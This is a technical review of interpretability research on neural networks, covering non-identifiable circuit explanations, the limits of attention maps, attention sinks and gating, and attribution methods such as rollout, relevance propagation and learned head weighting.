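Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the algorithm a network has learned and the units that carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which was small enough to check every part. All the explanations they compared were for one network with one set of parameters, so parameter symmetries cannot account for the differences between them.

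One common strategy starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when researchers delete the rest. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, they found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

In the other strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for units that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they replace these units' activations with those from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

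The totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in different units as two incompatible explanations, which raises the totals. They also ignored differences that only exchange 0 and 1, and left out circuit interpretations in which several units share a gate, which lowers them. Regardless of the count, two different algorithms passed the same causal test perfectly in the same network.

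Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

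Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. They acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but argue that someone would have to demonstrate this.

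### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested, it found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar false finding with an untrained version of BERT with random parameters.

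They ran 300 IMDb sentences through this network and averaged the token vectors of each. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each sentence's sentiment from its average vector. The probe did better than chance. A likely reason is that even a random network preserves some information about which words a text contains, and the probe can learn which words are positive.

Their remedy is to apply the same method to a trained network and to B random ones, and to compute

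p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The test used 1,000 sentences and 20 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, those on the middle layers passed the test.

With 20 random networks, p cannot be lower than 1/21 = 0.048. If even one random network does as well as BERT, p rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT's training contributed nothing, and BERT's later layers did tend to do better than the random networks.

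*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes such failures mainly to non-identifiability. This explains the XOR circuits better than the random BERT. In the BERT case, the probe's accuracy was well defined, and the mistake was to compare it with guessing. Comparing it with results from random networks corrects that mistake, but such a comparison wouldn't help anyone choose among 85 perfect circuits in a trained network.

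The paper usefully distinguishes identifiable questions, which have a unique answer, from non-identifiable ones, which don't. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, A and B, and either is enough to produce the answer. The effect of deleting A is identifiable, since it has a definite value that anyone with access to the network can measure. Whether A is *the* mechanism behind the answer is non-identifiable, because a circuit with only A and one with only B both reproduce the output.

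### Six networks that judge authenticity

Researchers sometimes use a network's explanations to learn about people. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested this practice with 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They kept six pretrained image networks unchanged and trained a small add-on for each to predict the average rating. They repeated the training ten times per network, each time with a new random starting point and a new division of the data.

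They then made heat maps with LIME, Grad-CAM and pixel masking. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network, while pixel masking hides parts of the image and records how the prediction changes.

The table shows how well the predictions correlated with people's ratings. Authenticity ratings correlated strongly with ratings of image quality (0.84), so the table also shows the correlation that remained after removing the effect of quality. The last column gives the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps from different training runs of the same network.

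| Network | Correlation with ratings | With quality removed | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

VGG16 and EfficientNetB3 predicted the ratings about equally well, but VGG16 relied almost entirely on image quality. Its heat maps were also among the most consistent, so an explanation can be stable and still highlight the wrong cue. The high agreement between runs is also less impressive than it looks, because all ten versions of a network shared everything except the small add-on.

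Different networks agreed much less. Their Grad-CAM maps correlated only moderately and their LIME maps weakly. The average correlations for pixel masking were near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about how people judge authenticity.

Each map may still be faithful to its own network, as the attention maps of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries may have been. The ratings don't determine which network, if any, relies on the same cues as people. Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained versions raised the correlation with the ratings to 0.73, but a heat map for this combined model still might not show the cues people use.

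### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful for predicting or controlling what the network does. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

An explanation can reproduce a network's output perfectly and still be useless for controlling that output. If pathways A and B can each produce an unwanted behaviour, a developer who deletes A will find that B still produces it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which this happened when researchers deleted components that had seemed causally important.

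The paper therefore lets researchers choose which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. They can then check whether one explanation has the lowest average error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only by a harmless symmetry, such as a rotation of the internal vectors. If several do equally well, the researchers should report all of them as a measure of their uncertainty.

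Others may want to restore uniqueness with stricter criteria. In the XOR experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify causally any component it leaves out. A circuit with only pathway A would fail because it ignores another pathway that can produce the answer.

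Current methods only partly implement this idea, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof that these methods can find explanations even in random networks. Méloux and colleagues did not test whether the full requirement would leave only one explanation for their XOR network.

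## What attention weights leave out in transformers

Even if attention weights were unique, they could be a poor guide to what a transformer's prediction depends on. Each weight multiplies a vector, but an attention map doesn't show the vector's length or the information it contains. A head can also assign a large weight while contributing almost nothing, and much of what reaches the output doesn't pass through that head.

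### The length of the vector

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. If the first token's vector has length 0.1 and the second's has length 5, the first contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much as the first, although it has a ninth of the weight.

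Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed norm-based analysis, which scores token j by the length of the vector it adds to the head's output for token i, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖. Here α_ij is the attention weight, and f(x_j) is the token's value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix.

They applied the method to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) averaged 22 percent of its mean, and the lengths varied systematically. For the separator token, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that gave it the most weight tended to give it a short vector, which largely cancelled the effect of the weight. The correlation was −0.34 for the special token at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

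The length of a word's vector also depended on how common the word is. The rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, an effect that an attention map can't show.

Translation offers an independent check, because people can mark which words correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight or the highest norm-based score. Using norms lowered the alignment error rate, but choosing the right layer lowered it much more. In the best layer, the rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with norms. Averaged over all layers, it was 68.5 percent with weights and 60.4 percent with norms.

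Length isn't enough either, because direction matters. In the three-word review, the vector for "film" has length 0.665 × 2.06 = 1.37 after weighting by attention, while the one for "dull" has length 0.245 × 4.12 = 1.01. Norm-based analysis would still rank "film" first, although "dull" does more to determine the prediction. The vector for "film" is long because of its first component, which the output layer doesn't use.

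### What a position contains

Transformers mix words too, as recurrent encoders do. After the first layer, a head averages vectors that already contain information from other positions.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. They computed how strongly the vector e_j at position j responds to a small change in each input token x_i, and expressed the response as a share of the total:

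c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

The table shows the results for the sentence pairs in MRPC.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The average input had 58 tokens, so an equal share would be 1.7 percent per token. In the last layer, an input token still contributed about six times that share to the representation at its own position, but nearly 90 percent of the representation came from other tokens. The nearest neighbours contributed most at every depth, although distant tokens contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones.

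Brunner and colleagues also tested whether a position's original token can still be identified from its hidden vector. They trained a linear map to convert hidden vectors back into input vectors, then looked for the closest token in the same input. This recovered 93 percent of tokens from the last layer, though having only a few dozen candidates per input made the task easier. The result shows that a vector can be recognisable as "film" while mostly reflecting other words. The word printed on an attention map therefore usually identifies the position's original token, but it poorly describes what the vector there contains.

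*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes a study by Voita and colleagues that found a different pattern. In models trained to fill in masked words, as BERT is, token identity partly disappeared in the early layers and returned in the last ones. The other study found that the share of a position's own token kept falling in BERT. The two studies used different measures, so both results may be right.

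In current language models, attention to the first token seems to limit how much information mixes between tokens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

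### Attention sinks

That special token is an attention sink, meaning it receives far more attention than its content would explain. In a typical prompt for the 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, it received almost 80 percent of all attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists other common sinks, including BERT's separator, strong delimiters in language models and patches of plain background in images.

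A common explanation is that softmax doesn't let a head attend to nothing. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so three tokens that all score −10 get the same weights as three that all score 0, one third each. If their values are 1, 2 and 3, the head outputs 2 even if none of them is relevant. If the three tokens score 0 and a fourth is added with a score of 5 and a value of 0, the fourth gets a weight of 0.980, the others get 0.007 each, and the output falls to 0.04. The head then contributes almost nothing, although an attention map would show nearly all its weight on one token.

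Hiding the sink and rescaling the other weights would make the map worse. The remaining three tokens would each show a weight of 33 percent, even though each contributed almost nothing to the head's output.

Barbero and colleagues examined a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head changes the text's representation very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

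Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention needs a sink for at least one such task. The model has to output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The proof for a single layer works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that, at a position without the trigger, the head puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens.
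2. The output there must be close to zero, so those tokens' value vectors must be close to zero.
3. At the trigger, the head needs the same value vectors to compute the average. If they are close to zero, it can't distinguish inputs that have different averages.
4. A model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger.

With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task with no weight on the first token. It replaces softmax with ReLU, so its weights don't have to sum to 1.

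The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention therefore never adds information from other tokens to the first token's vector. The first token's meaning hardly matters to its role as a sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models pretrained with a fixed token at a chosen position. When the fixed token was near the start of the text, it drew attention away from the first token, but when it was beyond about the sixteenth position, the first token became the sink again.

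### What sinks are good for

Researchers agree less about why training produces so many sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models need sinks to keep the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar, since every layer of averaging makes them more alike. They predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and reported evidence for both.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, propose that sinks help a head ignore distant text when the nearby words are enough for a prediction. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. In the standard model, 46.0 percent of heads had a strong first-token sink. That share fell to 13.0 percent when they trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, and to 1.2 percent with at least 2,048.

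This does not fit well with the idea that long texts make sinks necessary. Raising the maximum length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens also made almost no difference (46.3 and 46.0 percent) as long as the training still included short contexts. But in both accounts, a sink is a way to take in less from other tokens, and the accounts may describe different benefits of the same behavior.

Some attention sinks carry information. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, cites work by Fesser and colleagues that distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast information to other tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites an argument that a sink can encode global information about the input. So one can't dismiss a high weight on the first token without checking what its value vector contributes.

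Softmax may not be the whole cause of attention sinks either. Mamba models process text without softmax attention, but one can rewrite their computation as a matrix that resembles attention weights. Ran-Milo states that Mamba-based models have no sinks, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports one in Falcon-Mamba-7B. It found that the first token dominates nearly all others in the model's final layers.

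### Gated attention

If sinks exist because heads can't switch themselves off, adding a switch should remove them. A gate multiplies the output of head h by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = σ(xW_h) · head_h

Here x is the query token's vector, and W_h holds learned parameters. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares many kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters. The table shows the average share of attention on the first token and the perplexity (lower is better).

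| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One number per component of a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors, before averaging | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |

The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate and the gate depended on the current token. Sun and colleagues found the same in their 7-billion-parameter models. A gate of this kind reduced the share of heads with a strong sink from 46.0 to 4.5 percent, but a gate that did not depend on the input left it at 42.2 percent. They conclude that models use a sink as a substitute for a gate and stop using it when they have an actual gate.

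OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use another method, which adds a learned term exp(b) to the denominator of softmax. The term works like the fourth token in the example above but belongs to no position in the text, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1. It doesn't always replace the sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the added term absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the term out of its final design.

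Wang notes that production models now use the gates that Qiu and colleagues proposed. However, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence for these gates covers only texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Removing the sink makes attention maps look cleaner, but it doesn't make them more faithful. As *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the gate acts after softmax and doesn't change the weights, so they still sum to 1. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "dull" and the head's gate is 0.01, "dull" contributes less than 1 percent of its vector. In the version with one gate per head, the average gate was 0.172. The map doesn't include the gate's value, so a reader can't tell from it that a head is idle, which a sink would at least have hinted at.

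### Registers in image models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Their attention maps often highlight a few patches of sky or blank wall, which looks like a mistake to anyone who expects the map to outline the object. Su and colleagues classify these background patches as attention sinks.

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding register tokens, extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. The model can use these in place of background patches. Wang reports that Fesser and colleagues hold that registers suit sinks that broadcast information, while gates suit sinks that let a head do nothing. If they are right, high attention on a patch of sky can mean either that the head is idle or that the model has stored information about the whole image there. *BOS Summary* describes sinks on uninformative image patches as well as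 on the first token, so models that combine images and text have both locations to check.

### Routes around a head

Because of residual connections, the attention heads and the feed-forward network only add to the vector already at each position. If that vector has length 10 and the heads together add a vector of length 0.5, attention barely changes it, whatever the attention maps look like.

Sun and colleagues measured an extreme case in the Llama and Qwen models, where one or two early feed-forward blocks add enormous values to a few components of the first token's vector. Later blocks typically change those components by 100 to 1,000 times less, until a block near the end cancels the values. These feed-forward blocks help turn the first token into an attention sink, but attention maps don't show what they do.

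Information can also take many paths through the attention layers. Barbero and colleagues derived an upper limit on how strongly one token can influence another, with the attention weights held fixed. The limit is a sum over all paths through the layers, where each path contributes the product of its combined attention weights, one per layer. For an input of 58 tokens, there are 58¹¹, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, paths through BERT's 12 layers between any input token and any final position. A weight in a single attention map is one part of one factor in some of these products.

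To find out whether a head matters, researchers can remove it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes how Michel and colleagues (2019) set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero in turn. Most of the heads made little difference. Those with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important, and some that had seemed minor proved critical. (Every head's weights sum to 1, so "highest average" presumably refers to how concentrated they are.)

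More recent studies have found the same in large language models, and attention sinks may explain why. Sun and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 that identify "dormant" or "garbage" heads, which direct most of their attention to a sink and are largely redundant. These heads would look like some of the most focused in the model if judged by their attention maps.

Removal experiments can also mislead. Setting a head's output to zero, like deleting words, may produce inputs unlike those in training, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. If two heads do the same job, removing just one has little effect, as with redundant words in leave-one-out tests.

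### What attention patterns do show

An attention pattern shows where a head can move information from. Low weights are more informative than high ones, because a high weight only leaves open the possibility that a position contributes, while a weight as low as 0.001 practically rules out a direct contribution from that position through that head. In the most variable head that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, the longest vector had a length of 12.66, so with a weight of 0.001 it would contribute only 0.013.

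Attention patterns can also suggest what to test. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that link verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake". An observation like this doesn't show that the model uses the link, but it helps researchers choose which head to change and which sentences to try. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that researchers have since suppressed toxic output by changing selected heads.

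*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) uses interventions to trace an attention pattern, the first-token sink in GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), to three parts of the model: a constant added to every query, the first feed-forward layer's effect on the position information, and the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any of the three weakened the sink, removed it or moved it to another token in ordinary prose, mathematics and computer code.

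Such accounts depend on which inputs researchers try. Ran-Milo describes a head in Llama 2 7B, first documented by Guo and colleagues, that attends to many different tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Someone who removed this head and tested the model only on Wikipedia would probably conclude that the head does nothing.

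## Attribution methods built on attention

A transformer computes attention weights in many heads and layers, but explaining a prediction usually requires one score for each input word. Attribution methods produce such scores. Some use only the attention weights, while others add gradients, trace the output back through every layer, or use experiments to determine which heads are reliable.

### Attention rollout

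Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which follows the weights from the last layer back to the input:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix A.
2. Replace A by (A + I)/2, where I is the identity matrix, to account for the residual connection.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers. Row i of the product contains the input tokens' scores for position i in the last layer.

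The multiplication adds up all paths from an input token to the final position, and each path counts for the product of its weights.

Take a causal model with two tokens, where token 1 can attend only to itself. Suppose that in every layer token 2 gives each token a weight of 0.5. The rows of A are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the rows of (A + I)/2 are (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75). Each further layer moves a quarter of token 2's remaining score to token 1, and none of it can return. After L layers,

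score of token 1 = 1 − 0.75^L

The share that rollout assigns to token 1 is 25 percent after one layer, 82 percent after six and 97 percent after twelve, although token 2 never attends more to token 1 than to itself. Rollout doesn't use the value vectors, so the share is still 97 percent if token 1 is an attention sink with a value vector of zero, which adds nothing to the heads' outputs.

Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warn that in causal models the scores will be biased towards the first tokens, and recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

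### Attention flow

Their second method, attention flow, treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the final position. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) gives the formal conditions that no pipe may carry more than its capacity and that whatever enters an intermediate node must leave it. The narrowest pipe on a path therefore limits how much the path can carry, whereas rollout multiplies all the weights along the path.

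In the two-token model, the pipe from token 2 to token 1 has a capacity of 0.25 in each layer. Four layers can together carry 1 to token 1, the most that can leave the final position. The only path to token 2 consists of pipes with a capacity of 0.75. After twelve layers, flow gives token 1 a score of 1 and token 2 a score of 0.75, whereas rollout gives them 0.97 and 0.03. Flow scores don't have to sum to 1 because the method computes each one separately. The gap between the two tokens is much smaller with flow, but like rollout, flow ignores the value vectors.

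Attention flow is also slow to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of the input multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and compared the effects on the prediction with the attention scores. In the last layer, the average Spearman rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors haven't yet mixed, reached 0.69.

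The improvement nearly disappeared when DistilBERT classified sentiment, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps the maximum-flow calculation but sets the capacities differently.

### Attention times gradient

A simple way to bring in the value vectors is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output y changes when that weight changes:

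score_t = α_t · ∂y/∂α_t

In the three-word review, the network's score for the answer "negative", before σ turns it into a probability, is 0.601. If y is this score, attention times gradient gives the word contributions worked out earlier, with the signs reversed: −0.045 for "a", 0.979 for "dull" and −0.333 for "film". "Dull" now ranks first, and "film" has a negative score because it counts against the answer. For the answer "positive", all three signs would be reversed. Rollout can't make this distinction, because it gives the same map for either answer. Attention times gradient also gives a score of zero to a word whose value vector is zero, because changing that word's attention weight doesn't change y.

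In a deep network, the products are no longer exact contributions, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, until it reaches the words. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its central principle, conservation: in every layer, the relevance scores must add up to the output score. Where a layer computes a weighted sum, each input x_j receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

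R_j = Σ_i [x_j w_ji / Σ_k x_k w_ki] · R_i

The scores for the three-word review already satisfy this, since −0.045 + 0.979 − 0.333 = 0.601, up to rounding.

LRP is harder to apply to transformers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied it to one, but only to measure the relevance of the attention heads, without continuing back to the input words. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, extended LRP through the whole network, which required solving two problems.

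An attention head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Suppose a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give a product of 2, and that product has a relevance of 2. The general propagation rule multiplies each factor by the derivative of the product with respect to that factor. It therefore assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value, which doubles the total relevance to 4. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two shares to restore the original total, so each factor here receives 1.

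Residual connections have a different problem, which is that relevances can grow out of control over many layers even though their total stays correct. If a layer adds 101 and −100 to get 1, and that result has a relevance of 1, the rule assigns relevances of 101 and −100. The same rescaling changes these to 0.502 and 0.498. This keeps the calculation stable, but it gives the −100 almost half the credit for an output it worked against.

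For each layer, Chefer and colleagues then multiply the relevance R of every attention weight by its gradient ∇A, set negative results to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

As in rollout, the final map is the product of these matrices across layers, but the matrices have different entries. In the two-token model with a zero value vector for token 1, the gradient for that token's weight is zero, so its score is 0 instead of 97 percent.

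The map also depends on the chosen class. Mondal and Jagtap reproduce an example in which this method separates two dogs in one photograph, while rollout also highlights unrelated regions. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the method outperformed attention-only methods on images and text, and Chefer and colleagues later extended it to encoder-decoder models and to models that combine images with text.

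Other researchers changed the propagation rules. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that multiplying inputs by their gradients doesn't conserve relevance in attention heads, so some heads count too much or too little. It proposes a rule that does conserve relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early versions used special rules only in the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks.

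AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for the attention and normalization layers as well. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives an efficient form of it:

R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃y

Here ∇̃ is a gradient with modified rules at the non-linear, attention and normalization steps. For example, ordinary gradients count the result of the product 0.5 × 4 twice, and halving them restores the total. The calculation takes one backward pass, the procedure that computes ordinary gradients.

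Conservation ensures that the scores add up, even if they go to the wrong words. For example, a method that gave the whole 0.601 to "a" would still conserve relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about disagreements between LRP and deletion, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the existing rules leave out the role of token positions.

### Testing the sign of a score

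A word can strongly influence a model's prediction by counting against it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations correctly identify the direction of a word's influence. They removed or masked the item with the largest score, positive or negative. If the score was positive, the model's confidence in its answer should fall, so they counted a rise as a violation.

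In the three-word review, raw attention ranks "film" highest, but removing that word raises the network's confidence in "negative", so raw attention fails this test. Attention times gradient passes because it ranks "dull" highest, and removing that word lowers the confidence.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine methods on nine datasets. They also ran a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the input and averages the resulting drops in the model's confidence. A larger drop means the method found more important items. The simpler models in the table have an attention layer on top of a recurrent network, a convolutional network or image features.

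| Method | Wrong sign, simpler models | Fall in confidence, simpler models | Wrong sign, transformers | Fall in confidence, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 0.060 | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 0.248 | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 0.257 | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Rollout | – | – | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 0.310 | 50.1% | 0.090 |
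| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 0.370 | 41.9% | 0.120 |
| Attention × gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 0.359 | 28.7% | 0.127 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers | – | – | 26.5% | 0.194 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | – | – | 21.2% | 0.318 |

On transformers, attention times gradient across all layers performed best on both tests. This method, from later work by Chefer and colleagues, did better than their more complicated relevance method. Rollout was worse than raw attention on deletion and barely better on signs. On simpler models, Integrated Gradients narrowly did best on the deletion test. Both transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about images, so the ranking may differ for text-only tasks.

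The sign test puts raw attention at a disadvantage because attention weights are never negative and the test counts every weight as support. Gradients have an advantage because they estimate the same direction of change that the test measures. But the lack of a sign is only part of the problem with raw attention. On AG News, raw attention had the wrong sign in 28 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent when multiplied by only the gradient's sign, 7 percent when multiplied by only its size, and 3 percent when multiplied by the full gradient. The size-only version can't identify opposing words either, so it must have improved by ranking more important words at the top.

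Liu and colleagues also found that adding layers to a network increased the violations for almost every method, which suggests that these methods may work less well on large models.

### Learning which heads to trust

The methods so far combine heads by a fixed formula. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead learned how much weight to give each head. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini (a small language model) is given a report of an American football game and generates the statement that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to those three numbers in the report. Two other heads attend to parts that seem unrelated to the statement.

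Their method, AT2, scores a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, by

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to the source, averaged over the generated tokens, and θ_h is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and hid a random half of the source tokens, on average, 32 times in each. After each deletion they recorded how likely the model still was to produce its original answer. They chose the coefficients so that the sum of the remaining sources' scores correlated with this likelihood as closely as possible.

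AT2 was tested on new texts in two ways. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. The other removed random sets of sources and compared the predicted ranking of the resulting probabilities with the actual one. AT2 did better than gradients and attention averaged over all heads. It performed about as well as a method that fits a new model of deletion effects for every answer, which takes at least 32 extra runs of the language model per answer. Average attention did quite badly on Phi-3.5-mini, although AT2 used the same attention weights.

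Training takes about 64,000 runs of the language model, as many as the other method would need for 2,000 answers. The coefficients seem to transfer fairly well, since training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself.

Both tests favour AT2 because they measure the effects of the same kind of deletion that it was trained to predict. Such tests are reasonable if a user wants to know what would happen without a passage, but deletion is misleading when evidence is redundant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish passages that influence a statement from passages that support it. A passage may confirm what the model wrote even if the model would have written it anyway.

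Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a method called ExpNet on a different target, the words that people consider important. ExpNet is a small network that receives 24 numbers for each token, two from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer. The two numbers are the attention from BERT's classification token to that token and the attention in the opposite direction. ExpNet learned from words marked as reasons for the correct label. People marked these words in all but two datasets, where the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Mihaila always trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on a third, comparing its output with words that people had marked.

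The table gives F1 scores for agreement with those marks. SST-2 is about sentiment, CoLA about ungrammatical sentences, and HateXplain about hateful or offensive posts.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
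| Grad-CAM | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet scored highest on all three tasks. On CoLA, however, randomly chosen words scored higher than every established method, and ExpNet's 95 percent confidence interval, 0.389 to 0.547, only just excludes the random score. ExpNet also had an advantage in the comparison, because the number of words it marked could vary from text to text, while most of its rivals had to mark a fixed number. When only the ranking of words was measured, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

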